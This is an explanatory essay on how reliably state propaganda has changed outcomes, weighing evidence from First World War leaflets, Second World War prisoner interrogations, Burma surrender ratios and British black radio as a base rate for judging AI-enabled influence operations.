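# How often state propaganda changes outcomes: wartime evaluations and AI-enabled influence operations

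## What it means to ask how often propaganda changes outcomes

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to change what a foreign audience believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments have run such operations in both world wars, during the Cold War and since, first with leaflets and planted newspapers, then with radio stations, and later with networks of fake social media accounts. Some operators now use AI to write the material. Each operation aims at an outcome, meaning an event such as a vote, a surrender, a change of policy or the fall of a government. People have long disputed whether, and how often, operations cause such events, and those best placed to know have usually had a stake in the answer.

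### White, grey and black

Most influence operations work through propaganda. The US Army major and professor Paul Linebarger (1946), in *A Syllabus of Psychological Warfare*, defined military propaganda as the planned use of any kind of communication to affect the minds and emotions of a foreign group, hostile or friendly, for a specific purpose. Under this definition, propaganda need not be false. Practitioners classify propaganda by its apparent source, usually with colours. White propaganda states its source openly, grey propaganda leaves it unclear, and black propaganda gives a false one.

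The Operations Coordinating Board's *Principles to Assure Coordination of Gray Activities*, a secret American paper of the 1950s, distinguished grey propaganda from black. Grey was for material that would work better if the audience did not know the United States was behind it. Black material appeared to come from another source, usually a hostile one, and Washington would deny any involvement. Linebarger's syllabus, however, has only two classes and puts every concealed source under black, so a count of "black" operations in one archive may include operations that another archive files as grey.

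The surrender pass that the Allied command dropped on German troops in 1944 and 1945 was white propaganda. Linebarger (1948) explained in *Psychological Warfare* that it had red print and banknote-style engraving because the Allies thought Germans liked things official even in the middle of a collapse. Nabb Research Center's *The Colors of Propaganda* gives a grey example, a French anti-communist leaflet of 1940 with a line about reddening the flag with French blood and no sign of who produced it. Crewe House, the London office that ran British propaganda in enemy countries in 1918, produced a black example, a weekly "trench newspaper" for German soldiers that looked exactly like a German paper, down to the Kaiser's head in the title. In *Secrets of Crewe House* (1920), Sir Campbell Stuart, the office's former deputy director, put the run at 250,000 to 500,000 copies an issue and maintained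 that everything the office told the Germans was true.

### From output to outcome

Several steps separate that newspaper from a German surrender. The operator produces something (output). Some of the intended audience sees or hears it (exposure). Some of those people change their minds (belief), and some of those do something they would not otherwise have done (behaviour). If enough people act, or the right people do, the event itself may change. Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next, and the First World War has examples of propaganda succeeding at each step but failing at the one after it.

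Propaganda output is the easiest thing to count, but even those figures can be unreliable. Demm (2017), in *Propaganda at home and abroad*, reports that British balloons had carried 60 million leaflets and 10 million newspapers over the German lines by November 1918. He gives the total weight as 60,000 tons, but 30,000 balloons carrying two kilos of paper each would carry only 60 tonnes, which would leave less than a gram for each item.

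The best-known figures on exposure come from a manifesto by Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the German commander, which Stuart reprinted. German soldiers handed in 84,000 enemy leaflets in May 1918, 120,000 in June and 300,000 in July. Hindenburg took this as a measure of the propaganda assault, and Stuart added that soldiers must have taken hundreds of thousands more home. But the army was paying three marks for the first copy of any unknown leaflet and threatening men who kept them, so the rise could reflect more leaflets, more obedience or more interest in the reward.

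A soldier who read a leaflet did not necessarily believe it. Demm writes that many Germans distrusted the pictures of comfortable prison camps because they had heard stories of forced labour in Africa and of Allied troops shooting men who had surrendered. A report that reached the British Foreign Office in September 1918 described soldiers eagerly reading leaflets of a kind they had often thrown away or laughed at before. The informant believed this was because recent events had shaken them.

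Soldiers did not always act on their beliefs immediately either. In trench warfare, a man who had given up on the war had few safe ways to leave. He had many once the front began to move in the summer of 1918, and German desertions rose. A change in the fighting could therefore lead men to act on doubts that had built up for years, whether from leaflets or anything else.

Propaganda can change behaviour without changing the outcome, and this is the distinction people most often overlook. Germany set up comfortable camps for prisoners from groups it hoped to win over, including one for Muslims at Wünsdorf near Berlin. Of some 4,000 men there, 1,133 (28 per cent) joined the Ottoman army on the Mesopotamian front. That is a high rate, but Britain still took Baghdad in March 1917.

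Because the proportions at each step multiply, the final effect shrinks quickly. Suppose 40 per cent of an electorate sees a campaign, one in ten of those people change their minds, and one in five of those vote differently as a result. The campaign has then changed the votes of 0.8 per cent of the electorate, which can reverse a result with a margin of half a point but not one with a margin of ten points. Some operations avoid these losses by targeting a few officials, or by getting a newspaper to publish a forgery and so spread it for them. Analysts therefore watch for breakout, the spread of content beyond an operation's own accounts to real users, news media or public figures. Ben Nimmo's six-step Breakout Scale, published in 2020, rates this spread. Breakout is still part of the exposure step, because a story can reach the evening news without persuading anyone.

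Much of the disagreement among modern reviewers comes from looking at different steps between propaganda and outcomes. Carnegie Endowment (2021), a think tank, reviewed studies that compared people exposed to an influence operation with people who were not, and reported measurable effects on beliefs and behaviour. The strongest findings came from four to thirty years of exposure to traditional mass media and from a few days of exposure on social media. *Mass Media, Propaganda, and Social Influence*, a re-analysis of 82 such studies, upheld the conclusion but found the effects small. The 2024 article *From Panic to Policy* argues that scholars have no consensus on whether foreign propaganda works, and warns against treating a burst of online activity as a sign of influence. These positions are closer than they sound, because propaganda could shift beliefs slightly while changing very few elections,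 and none of the reviews shows that such shifts change elections.

### Base rates and counterfactuals

Four terms from statistics help here, and they are easier to explain with an example unrelated to war. Suppose a driving school offers a weekend refresher course. Last year 200 of its pupils sat the test. Of the 100 who took the course, 70 passed, and of the 100 who did not, 60 passed. The 70 per cent is a base rate, the frequency of a result in past cases of the same kind, and it is a sensible first guess at the chance that the next pupil who takes the course will pass.

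The counterfactual is what would have happened to those pupils without the course. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 60 of them would have passed anyway, so the course changed the result for roughly ten pupils in a hundred, not 70. Its effect size, the difference it makes, is ten percentage points.

A woman who has already failed twice signs up for the course. Twenty of last year's course-takers had also failed twice before, and eight of them passed. Her chance of passing is 70 per cent if the school compares her with everyone who took the course and 40 per cent if it compares her only with those who had failed twice. The group that supplies the rate is called the reference class. The school has to choose one, and that choice can affect the estimate more than any later refinement.

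For most wartime propaganda, we know only what happened after it was used. An army received leaflets and then surrendered, but no identical army fought the same battles without leaflets. Historians have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the army's collapse began before the propaganda did. *From Panic to Policy* describes a similar problem with online media, where researchers have no unexposed community to use as a control group.

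### Which operations to count

The reference class is harder to choose for propaganda than for the driving school, because nobody has a full list of operations. In an invented example, states ran 1,000 influence operations, outsiders detected 200 of them, and ten of those became famous. Five operations changed an outcome, of which four were famous and one was never detected. The success rate is then 0.5 per cent for all operations, 2 per cent for detected operations and 40 per cent for famous ones, and each figure is correct for its reference class.

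Famous operations are nearly always the worst guide to how often propaganda changes outcomes, because people remember them for the dramatic events that followed. Detected operations could be biased in either direction. Clumsy operators get caught more often, which would make detected operations seem less effective than operations overall, but large and ambitious campaigns are also harder to hide, which would have the opposite effect. A success that was completely hidden would not be counted until an archive opened. Linebarger, who spent five years in American psychological warfare, thought that "neither success nor defeat are measurable factors" in it. That is too pessimistic for some cases, but it is a fair warning about the full set of operations.

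How often propaganda changes outcomes also depends on what counts as one operation. In 1918, German soldiers picked up leaflets from the French, from a War Office section that had been at work since June 1916, from the Americans after 29 August and from Crewe House after 4 September. Someone who believes that leaflets broke the German army could count this as one success or as four.

### How leaflets got the credit for 1918

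The German defeat in 1918 is the most famous case, and much of propaganda's later reputation rests on it. On 1 October 1918 General Erich Ludendorff, who had in practice directed the German war effort since 1916, told a group of officers that the war was lost. Albrecht von Thaer recorded Ludendorff's reasons in his diary entry for that day, *Erich Ludendorff Admits Defeat*. Ludendorff said that Bulgaria had dropped out of the war, Austria and Turkey were nearly finished, socialist ideas had poisoned the army, and the situation had worsened rapidly since the great Allied attack at Amiens on 8 August.

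In his memoirs, published the following August, Ludendorff gave enemy propaganda a leading role. He wrote that it had hypnotised the Germans "as a rabbit is by a snake" (quoted by HistoryNet). *The Reception of Erich Ludendorff's Memoirs* (Fahrenwaldt, 2021) reports that he fled to Sweden after the armistice and wrote 270,000 words there by the end of February, with almost no access to official documents, while part of the public held him personally responsible for the death of a generation. The memoirs also list the British blockade and the Allies' superiority in men and materiel as causes of the defeat, but the afterword omits them and blames only revolutionaries and weak governments for the collapse of an army it describes as otherwise undefeated. The military historian Hans Delbrück, reviewing the memoirs, called every sentence "an absurdity, a historical falsity".

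The story appealed to the losers because, if leaflets and agitators had broken the nation's will, the generals had not lost the war. Barth (2014), in *Stab-in-the-back Myth*, adds that fighting had not reached German soil, so ordinary people had seen little of the defeat and found a hidden cause believable. Nationalist politicians used the legend in election campaigns for years. Ludendorff attributed the demoralisation of the home front to British propaganda.

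The British propagandists readily agreed. Stuart devoted a chapter of his book to "Tributes from the Enemy" and argued that an enemy's praise can usually be trusted "when there is no underlying motive". Ludendorff had a strong motive, and Hindenburg's was nearly as strong, since his manifesto warned his own troops against the leaflets and he had reason to make them sound deadly. The leaflets he described also seem to have come from an office other than Crewe House. His figures cover May to July 1918, and by Demm's dating Crewe House made no leaflets for German troops until September. Stuart did share the credit with the War Office, but his readers mostly remembered Crewe House. A reviewer in The Spectator (1920) accepted that its work had hastened the end of the war, and noted that its last four months had cost only £31,360.

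The timing is the strongest evidence against the legend. Britain and France sent large numbers of leaflets to the German front from the autumn of 1917, yet the following spring the German army launched its largest offensive in the west for years. Its morale broke after that offensive failed and the Allies began to advance. Demm thinks the fate of Ludendorff's army was settled before Crewe House sent it any leaflets, and Schramm, in *British Journalism in the Great War*, treats the effectiveness of Crewe House's campaign against Germany as a myth.

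Some evidence does suggest that propaganda had an effect. Demm accepts that Crewe House helped to destabilise the Austro-Hungarian front in Italy in the spring of 1918, where the Allies were addressing Czech, Polish and South Slav soldiers while moving towards support for their national movements. He also judges that the most convincing theme in the leaflets for Germans was the number of Americans arriving in France. This was true, and German soldiers would have met the Americans with or without the leaflets, so it is hard to tell what the leaflets added. In 1946 Linebarger discounted the German tributes to Allied propaganda but still called propaganda "a major ingredient of Allied victory", though he was a propagandist himself. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that leaflets brought forward some surrenders in an army that was already losing, but none of these witnesses could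 say how many or by how long.

The legend still influenced how people thought about propaganda. The exiled Kaiser called Northcliffe's propaganda "colossal". Hitler believed in the power of the British press, and his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, studied British methods and copied some of them. American writers between the wars assumed that the media acted directly and powerfully on a pliable public. Later scholars mocked this idea as the "magic bullet" model and gradually gave it up.

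### The question for AI

AI has revived the argument about how much propaganda matters. In *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, Bateman and Jackson (2024) suggested that generative AI might not make much difference, because realistic and personalised falsehoods are not necessarily what drives people's beliefs. The tools they were judging, those of January 2024, are now far out of date, but better tools alone do not refute their reasoning, because it is more about audiences than tools.

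AI most obviously changes output, which Crewe House never lacked. A system that could find the right readers, or hold a persuasive conversation with each of them, would also increase exposure and belief. It would have much less effect on a soldier's chances of getting out of a trench or on the margin in an election. A forecast of how often AI-enabled operations will change outcomes therefore needs a base rate from past operations, with the reference class stated, and an adjustment for the steps that AI improves.

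## What prisoners and official reviewers said about Allied propaganda in the Second World War

In 1918 the case for leaflets rested largely on what German commanders wrote about them. In the Second World War, Allied interrogators also asked thousands of German prisoners which leaflets they had seen, whether they had believed them and how they had come to surrender. After the war, several officials and scholars used the prisoners' answers to try to work out what the leaflets had achieved.

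Most of this evidence passed through two organisations. The Political Warfare Executive (PWE), which the British government set up in September 1941, ran propaganda to enemy and occupied countries. From 1944 the Psychological Warfare Division, an Anglo-American staff at General Eisenhower's headquarters (SHAEF), directed propaganda in support of the armies in western Europe. The US Army's General Board reported in *Psychological Warfare in the European Theater* that a single American army group distributed 520 million leaflets and miniature newspapers in the nine months from August 1944. The Board added that such statistics had little value for judging success.

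### How interrogators judged a leaflet

Herz (1949), who wrote Allied leaflets, gives the fullest account of how they were evaluated. *Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* lists six kinds of evidence. Interrogators counted the leaflets that prisoners were carrying and asked prisoners what they remembered and thought of them. Cooperative prisoners reported whether soldiers behind the German lines had discussed a leaflet favourably, and described in detail how they had surrendered. Intelligence officers also watched for German propagandists who answered or copied a leaflet, and searched captured documents for what German commanders wrote about morale.

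Most of this evidence concerns exposure and belief. Only the prisoners' accounts of their own surrender concern behaviour, and the prisoners were explaining themselves to their captors. Martin Herz was hardly neutral either, since he was chief leaflet writer at the Psychological Warfare Division and had earlier run both leaflet writing and prisoner interrogation for the Fifth Army's propaganda team in Italy.

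His method did catch mistakes. The team in Italy received a leaflet from home about life in British, American and Canadian prison camps. Its photographs were genuine and showed a camp orchestra, prisoners playing billiards and a Canadian camp that had once been a hotel. The team tried it on Germans in a prisoner enclosure at Aversa, near Naples. These men liked their treatment, and many told the team that they would have surrendered earlier if they had known how good it was, but they refused to believe the pictures. German soldiers also laughed at the idea that prisoners in America had eggs for breakfast, which was true. The team threw the whole shipment away. Later leaflets described being a prisoner as no fun, but better than being dead.

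The result at Aversa deserves more trust than most prisoner testimony, because men who wanted to please their captors would have praised the leaflet.

Interviews with prisoners also shaped the Safe Conduct leaflet, which instructed Allied soldiers to treat the bearer well. The first edition, from the summer of 1944, had the American seal, the British royal crest and a standard text in English and German. By the sixth printing, in March 1945, the writers had moved the German text above the English and added notes saying that the English was a translation and that the pass was valid for one or several men. They had also added Eisenhower's signature, and then his printed name because German soldiers could not recognise the signature. They had changed the colour from green to red to make the leaflet easier to see on the ground, though Linebarger attributed the choice to the German taste for official-looking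 paper.

The General Board thought this was probably the most effective leaflet of the war. It also believed the leaflet's form and wording never changed once established, but the first and sixth editions, which Herz reproduced, are plainly different.

The writers could learn from this kind of testing which of two leaflets a German soldier would find more convincing, but not how many men had surrendered because of either one.

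German replies to Allied leaflets are even weaker evidence. In January 1944 the Allies landed at Anzio, behind the main German front in Italy, and dropped a leaflet on that front predicting that the German retreat would be blocked and a battle of encirclement would begin. The Germans contained the landing. They then dropped copies of the leaflet, with jeers, on American soldiers, who had never seen it and did not care. Herz took this as a lesson against making predictions. It also shows that enemy propagandists can take great interest in a leaflet that has not influenced any soldiers.

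Captured orders have a different weakness, because they can reflect what commanders already believed about propaganda rather than its effect on their troops. Streatfield (1949), in *The Major Developments in Political Warfare Throughout the War, 1938-1945*, a top-secret history written from British government files, quoted a directive of 4 February 1944 by a German divisional commander in the west. He warned that enemy agitation was having more effect every month, but his main argument was that propaganda had worn down the German people in the previous war and helped to cause the collapse. This was Ludendorff's account of 1918. The directive is evidence of how far that account had spread, but doubtful evidence of how leaflets were affecting the commander's men.

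### How many soldiers saw the material

Exposure was the easiest thing to measure, and it was high. According to PWE figures in Streatfield, 77 per cent of prisoners questioned in Normandy admitted to reading Allied leaflets, and 40 per cent had one with them when captured. *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (Shils and Janowitz, 1948) puts the Normandy figure at up to 90 per cent. Over the whole western campaign, between 60 and 80 per cent of prisoners had seen a leaflet since D-Day. A few samples suggested that only about 20 per cent had seen one in any single month, so a man who saw one leaflet in June could count as exposed for the whole campaign.

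The figure was much lower for a single publication, *Nachrichten für die Truppe* ("News for the Troops"), a German-language newspaper that Allied aircraft dropped on German units every night. Its print runs were between 250,000 and 750,000 copies around the time of the invasion. In late December 1944 interrogators asked 2,350 German prisoners whether they had come across it in combat. Woodward's *‘Show it only to your intimate friends’* reports from PWE files that 96 had seen it, about 4 per cent. All but six of the 96 had read it, and over 70 per cent of the readers had passed their copy on to another soldier, against regulations.

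PWE estimated that each copy reached over three German soldiers. The pass-on rate gives roughly the same number. If seven readers in ten hand the paper on, and their comrades do the same, the expected number of readers is 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² and so on, which adds up to 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3. Shils and Janowitz cite a readership study that found between four and five. Both estimates apply only to copies that somebody picked up. At its height in 1944 the paper had a circulation of 6.5 million copies a month, which would have meant some 20 million readings a month if each copy had found three readers. Only one prisoner in 25 had ever seen the paper, so there could not have been that many readings, and most copies must have ended up in fields, woods and rivers.

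PWE knew about this problem. For most of the war the Royal Air Force dropped leaflets only as a by-product of raids planned for other purposes, and leaflets for Bavarian Catholics once came down on the Ruhr. Crews wanted to get rid of the bundles quickly and dropped some into the North Sea. In April 1943 a British agent who had travelled widely in France reported not having seen a single British leaflet, and called them a "sheer waste of paper, time and money". Other reports in the same files describe a Dutch black market in British magazines and Belgians whose morale the leaflets had greatly lifted, so an official could have found quotations either to defend the programme or to attack it.

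### Why readers kept fighting

Up to nine in ten prisoners taken in Normandy had read the leaflets, yet German morale there was very high and resistance was stiff, which suggests that exposure alone was not enough to break morale. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz tried to explain why, using interrogations of prisoners, captured German orders, and a monthly opinion poll that the Psychological Warfare Division took among captured soldiers. Janowitz had already co-written a study of the poll. Their paper became a standard text. The communications scholar Wilbur Schramm (1954) reprinted it in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, a reader that grew out of training material for the US Information Agency, the American government's overseas propaganda service.

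Shils and Janowitz argued that a German soldier's willingness to fight depended mainly on his primary group, the small circle of comrades and junior officers he lived with. As long as that group held together, attacks on Hitler or the Nazi Party gave him no reason to leave it. The monthly poll showed no significant fall in attachment to Nazi ideology until February and March 1945, when small units were breaking up under very heavy pressure. Allied writers had devoted a great deal of space to attacks on German leaders, but about 5 per cent of prisoners mentioned them. A similarly small minority remembered anything about Allied plans for the occupation. Prisoners remembered the promises of good treatment best.

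The most useful numbers come from an intensive study of 150 men captured in October 1944. Of these, 65 per cent had seen Allied leaflets, and most of those said they believed them. Yet the group had fought obstinately and included few deserters, if any. About forty of the men explained what they meant by believing the leaflets. Five said the leaflets had helped them and their comrades to surrender. Seven said they had believed the leaflets but had been powerless to act on them. Eight said they had believed them but, as soldiers and decent men, would never have thought of deserting. Another 22 said events had confirmed the leaflets, but implied that this had mattered little to them in battle.

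About one in eight of the men who gave an explanation credited the leaflets with any part in their surrender. If none of the other prisoners would have done so, the share of all 150 is just over 3 per cent. The sample is tiny and unrepresentative, but this is one of the few cases in the wartime record where anyone followed the same people from exposure through belief to behaviour.

Propaganda worked better once a unit had fallen apart. Loudspeaker teams talked to isolated groups, described their position to them, arranged a local ceasefire and explained how to come over safely. The American Fourth Armored Division reported that its team brought in over 500 prisoners during a four-day advance from the Kyll river to the Rhine. Shils and Janowitz credited the loudspeaker teams only with giving instructions to men who already wanted to surrender. Leaflets aimed at larger units that the Allies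 had cut off were less successful, because those units usually still held together and nobody could arrange a ceasefire. Herz could not find a single case in the war of an ultimatum making a surrounded unit give up. The General Board listed the ultimatum at Aachen among its examples of well-concentrated propaganda, but the garrison rejected it and fought on for more than a week.

The propagandists replied that they had never expected immediate desertions. Herz's intended reader was the "potential waverer", a man who would not run away but might let himself be captured if his position became hopeless. One of the leaflets Herz rated most highly made six short points, among them that Germany had lost the war, that the Allies could spare only men who did not force them to use their weapons, and that prisoners were treated decently. It left the decision to the reader and asked him only to remember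 what he had read if his situation ever became desperate. Another leaflet taught German soldiers to pronounce "I surrender". On this view, a leaflet dropped in June might have its effect the following March, so a survey in October would be too early to detect it. This is plausible but very hard to test, because by March the reader's unit had collapsed and men who had never seen a leaflet were surrendering too.

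Some later historians give ideology much more weight in explaining German endurance, and hold that many soldiers brought Nazi beliefs into the war, especially in Russia. Streatfield attributed that endurance to the strict discipline of the army and the Party, and to Goebbels's success in persuading Germans that unconditional surrender meant the end of their nation. Shils and Janowitz also record threats against deserters' families, which could account for the seven men who felt powerless. Comradeship, conviction or fear might each keep a man at his post even if he believed a leaflet, and the Allies could do little about any of them from the air.

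### Prisoners as witnesses

Nearly all these figures describe men who had become prisoners, and their captors could not put the same questions to soldiers who had died or were still fighting. Readership among prisoners alone cannot show whether leaflets had any effect. In a hypothetical regiment of 1,000 men, 770 have read a leaflet and 230 have not. If the enemy captures 77 of the readers and 23 of the others, an interrogator would correctly report that 77 per cent of prisoners had read the leaflets. But the leaflets would have made no difference, because one in ten men in each group was captured. To detect an effect, the interrogator would also need to know the share of readers among the men who were not captured.

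Leaflets found in prisoners' pockets are similarly hard to interpret. A soldier with a Safe Conduct pass may have surrendered because of it, or he may have picked it up after deciding to surrender. He might also have kept it just in case, as many German soldiers in Italy did, or meant to sell it, since some sectors had a black market in Allied leaflets.

Prisoners also had reasons to say what their captors wanted to hear. In *First-Hand Report on the German Soldier*, Denny (1945), a newspaper correspondent who questioned men fresh from the front, described prisoners who were shaking and afraid that they would be shot. In July 1944 a member of parliament quoted an officer in Normandy who had seen the same fear, and added that some Germans had preferred suicide to capture. In the same army, 77 per cent of prisoners had read leaflets, many of which promised good treatment. Shils and Janowitz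 concluded that German soldiers came to have no fear of capture by the British or Americans, and perhaps most did lose that fear in time. But a prisoner who still half expected to be shot was unlikely to tell an interrogator that Allied leaflets were worthless.

Evidence from prisoners can also understate the effect of leaflets. The Allies had overrun many prisoners who had not chosen to surrender, and a sample full of such men would obscure the effect on those who surrendered willingly. Some soldiers may also have blamed tanks and aircraft because they were too proud to admit that a leaflet had persuaded them.

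### The verdict of the secret history

Streatfield wrote in 1949 for other official historians, and was readier than most wartime reviewers to admit how little anyone knew. According to Streatfield, most of the evidence on results gave the number of people who had read leaflets or heard broadcasts, and seldom the effect on them. PWE had a figure of 51 per cent, for example, for the share of Prussia's population that listened to Allied radio, and researchers have since studied the BBC's reach with better methods. Streatfield found that "very little is known" about the effect on the German public. Events had probably done more than Allied propaganda to convince the Germans that defeat was certain.

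There was good reason for this conclusion. Allied military authorities maintained that German morale had not suffered, and the German armies fought desperately to the end. Late in 1944 the Allies drew up a plan to break Germany's will to resist, which Streatfield called "pretty ineffective". Meanwhile, almost a third of Germans had lived through bombing, their armies had lost France, and the Russians were in East Prussia. Leaflets probably told them little about how the war was going that they could not see for themselves.

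Streatfield nevertheless ended the discussion of Germany with the view of Sir Robert Bruce Lockhart, the head of PWE, who was satisfied that British propaganda had made a real difference. Lockhart claimed that Britain's secret propaganda, which included its black radio stations, had a "very considerable effect" in sapping the German war machine. He claimed only "some share" in the demoralisation of the German people for leaflets and open broadcasts. His evidence was that Germany's collapse was so complete, but a country that enemy armies have overrun from both sides will collapse completely with or without leaflets.

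Lockhart also blamed the Allied policy, announced in January 1943, of accepting only unconditional surrender. Under it, propagandists who worked openly could promise only that surrender would not mean extermination. If he was right, the poor results in Germany were due as much to the terms on offer as to the limits of propaganda, and propagandists with better terms might have done more. Anthony Eden, the wartime Foreign Secretary, defended the policy, and Streatfield left the question open.

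All these reviewers had some interest in the answer. Lockhart had run PWE, and Herz had written the leaflets. Streatfield openly doubted Lockhart's impartiality. He also doubted that of Sir Cyril Radcliffe, who thought the propaganda teams with the armies had been overstaffed but had worked at the Ministry of Information, a rival department. Even the secret history depended heavily on an unpublished account by David Garnett, who had served in PWE. Generals may have had the opposite bias, since crediting leaflets with persuading Germans left less credit for their own troops. The most convincing statements are therefore those that went against the speaker's interest. Herz admitted that his side had very little evidence that the enormous numbers of leaflets dropped on German civilians had any effect. Streatfield found evidence of the leaflets' effect "sadly lacking" in the Balkans and central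 Europe, where aircraft from Bari in southern Italy dropped 982 million of them in nine months.

### Italy, the resistance and the Indian National Army

The strongest claims of success concern audiences that already wanted to do what the propagandists asked. Lockhart and several French resistance leaders credited British broadcasts to occupied France and Belgium with keeping hope alive and becoming the backbone of the resistance. As many as 1,400 railway incidents in September and October 1943 followed a propaganda campaign against German transport in western Europe. But other British agents were sending in saboteurs and explosives at the time, and French railwaymen had their own reasons for wrecking German trains.

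Italy was the most impressive case. Harold Macmillan, the British minister in Algiers, ranked political warfare first among the causes of the Italian armistice of September 1943, and Eisenhower praised it as an integral part of the fighting forces. Late in the war, leaflets led hundreds of men to desert from one Italian Fascist formation, and on another occasion a single broadcast brought in 47 men. When Marshal Graziani, who commanded a Fascist army in the north, came into Allied custody, he agreed to broadcast an order to surrender, and his troops began to obey within hours.

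These reports describe behaviour and not just readership, so they are better evidence than most of the evidence from Germany, but they still need some discounting. When the Italian government signed the armistice, it had already lost Sicily and removed Mussolini, and Allied troops landed on the mainland that same day. Graziani's men were obeying their own commander, days before the war ended. The 47 deserters are the clearest example because they responded so directly to one broadcast, but nobody recorded how many similar broadcasts brought in no one.

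The other success was propaganda aimed at the Indian National Army, which fought beside the Japanese and had recruited many of its men from Indian prisoners of war. Streatfield reported that the vast majority of its soldiers surrendered when they got the chance. In Burma in the autumn of 1944, three out of four of those who surrendered told the British that propaganda was the reason. This is the highest such figure in the secret history, and probably the least reliable. Many of these men had changed sides to join the army and could expect a charge of treason when they went back, so they had a motive to tell British officers that the leaflets had persuaded them. The disastrous defeat their Japanese allies had just suffered at Imphal may also have led them to surrender. Even so, propaganda that told them how to return and what would happen to them may well have been worth more here than anywhere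 in Germany, because they were going back to an army they had once belonged to.

### Japanese surrenders in Burma

Japanese soldiers were a much harder audience, but for them the official reviewers did have figures on surrenders. In the first three months of 1944, before the Allied "surrender" campaign got under way in South-East Asia, the number of Japanese who surrendered was 0.6 per cent of the number killed. In June and July 1945 it was 12.5 per cent. Streatfield called this a satisfactory result of the propaganda.

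The ratio rose 21-fold, but crediting the leaflets with the whole rise assumes that without them it would still have been 0.6 per cent in the summer of 1945. More Japanese soldiers would have surrendered in any case, because the war in Burma had turned against them. In early 1944 their army was about to invade India. By July 1945 the British had retaken Mandalay, won the battle of Meiktila and, on 3 May, captured Rangoon. Germany had surrendered, a large Japanese force was trapped in the Pegu Yoma mountains, and a Japanese soldier might be hungry, lost and separated from his unit.

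The estimated effect of the leaflets depends heavily on how many Japanese would have surrendered without them. For every 1,000 Japanese killed, six surrendered in the first period and 125 in the second. If defeat alone would have raised the number to 60, the leaflets added 65, but if it would have raised the number to 110, they added only 15. The official figures don't show which guess is closer.

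The ratio of surrenders to deaths can also rise because fewer men are killed. If 12 men surrender in each of two periods, but 2,000 die in the first and 96 in the second, the ratio rises from 0.6 to 12.5 per cent. Nothing so extreme happened in Burma, but part of any rise in the ratio can come from a change in the fighting. Allied soldiers may also have become readier to take prisoners as the danger to themselves fell, which would raise the number of surrenders regardless of what the Japanese had read.

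The rise in the surrender ratio only loosely matches the timing of the leaflets. In South-East Asia the number dropped rose from 250,000 a month to 1.5 million by July 1944 and peaked at over 20 million in April 1945. After the fall of Rangoon the number fell sharply, and the Allies turned their main effort to Malaya and Siam. The propaganda units at the front had had little to do since Meiktila, because the army was advancing too fast for them. The surrender ratio was highest after the leaflet campaign had peaked, when the Japanese army's military disaster was greatest.

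The leaflets probably caused some of the increase in surrenders, for two reasons. First, the planners of the offensive that began in December 1944 already wrote of maintaining an increased rate of surrender, so the rise had started before the final rout, though after the defeat at Imphal. Second, propagandists ran an intensive campaign against the men trapped in the Pegu Yoma in June and July, the same period as the 12.5 per cent figure. The leaflets' share of the increase may be large if trapped soldiers who expected torture needed a leaflet to learn that they had any alternative to death. In that case, defeat and propaganda each depended on the other. Streatfield's account suggests that the persuasion was only partial, since some of these men came to believe from the leaflets that the British would treat them well but still feared what would happen to them when they went home to Japan.

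## Black and grey radio in the Second World War

Lockhart claimed that secret propaganda, including PWE's radio stations, had sapped the German war machine. The stations' announcers pretended to be Germans broadcasting from German territory. Many Germans listened, but it is much less certain that they believed the pretence, and there are very few recorded cases of anyone acting differently because of a broadcast.

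### Der Chef and the soldiers' station

The stations were mostly the work of Sefton Delmer, a British journalist who had grown up in Berlin and travelled with Hitler's entourage during the 1932 election campaign. Britain already had a secret station on which exiled German left-wingers called for a revolution. According to *Music Goes to War* (Studdert, 2014), Delmer thought it sounded like any other enemy broadcast, except that its speakers said "we Germans" where the BBC said "you Germans". He proposed to undermine Hitler by pretending to support him.

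Gustav Siegfried Eins, or GS1, went on the air on 23 May 1941, a few months before PWE took over secret propaganda from the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British sabotage organisation. The name stood for the letters G and S in the German spelling alphabet, followed by "one", and Delmer left listeners to guess what it meant. Rowen (2003), in a paper for the New York Military Affairs Symposium, describes how an announcer first read out messages in a simple code, such as one telling Hans to meet Johan at the Odeon. Germany had many Odeon cinemas, so the police would have many places to watch. Then came "Der Chef" ("the Chief"), played by Peter Seckelmann, an exile from Berlin. The Chief was presented as an old-school Prussian officer who was loyal to Hitler and coarsely abusive about Nazi Party officials. When the Admiralty asked for material to spread discontent among U-boat crews,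 Delmer gave the Chief a graphic story about an admiral's orgy.

PWE ended the series in 1943 by staging the Chief's murder on the air. An engineer who knew no German later broadcast the recording again by mistake.

Delmer's next stations copied the German forces' own stations for their troops. Atlantiksender, for U-boat crews, started early in 1943, and Soldatensender Calais ("Soldiers' Radio Calais") followed that autumn, from studios in the English village of Milton Bryan. Both played dance music all night, with live news in between. The news was convincing because much of it was real. PWE had a teleprinter that a German news agency's correspondent had left in London in 1939, and it still received the official German service. Naval intelligence supplied football results and promotions from the U-boat flotillas. Birthdays and births came from prisoners' letters, and gossip and the latest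 slang came from microphones hidden in their quarters.

Smithsonian magazine's *One of the Allies' Secret Weapons Against the Nazis* (2026) quotes Delmer's recipe for a bulletin: "Cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt." The cover was accurate news and music. The dirt was the planted story, which usually exaggerated something true, such as by reporting casualties as a little higher or food as a little scarcer than they were. His staff had a rule never to lie by accident, because one careless mistake could lose the listeners' trust.

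The transmitter mattered as much as the scripts. RCA had built it for a New York station at ten times the legal power limit, and the British took it over when the regulator refused to raise the limit. They called it Aspidistra and ran it at 600 kilowatts. It broadcast on medium wave, which the cheap "people's receiver" in 65 per cent of German homes could pick up. That receiver had no shortwave band, so it could not pick up GS1, which had broadcast only on shortwave. Soldatensender Calais also stayed on the air during bombing raids, when German stations shut down so that aircraft could not navigate by their signals.

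Each night Delmer's staff turned the station's scripts into *Nachrichten für die Truppe*, a newspaper that American bombers dropped on German units. Sharing stories kept the two consistent, but it also revealed that the supposedly German station was Allied. Studdert puts the print run at about two million copies a day, well above the figures in PWE's files, but very few of the prisoners questioned in December 1944 had come across the paper.

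### Who listened, and who was fooled

In February 1945 a German who had already deserted wrote to "Vicky", the flirtatious presenter whom the refugee actress Agnes Bernelle played on Delmer's stations, to ask whether she was as sweet as her voice. He did not link his desertion to the broadcasts in the letter, and he suspected that the station was not what it claimed to be.

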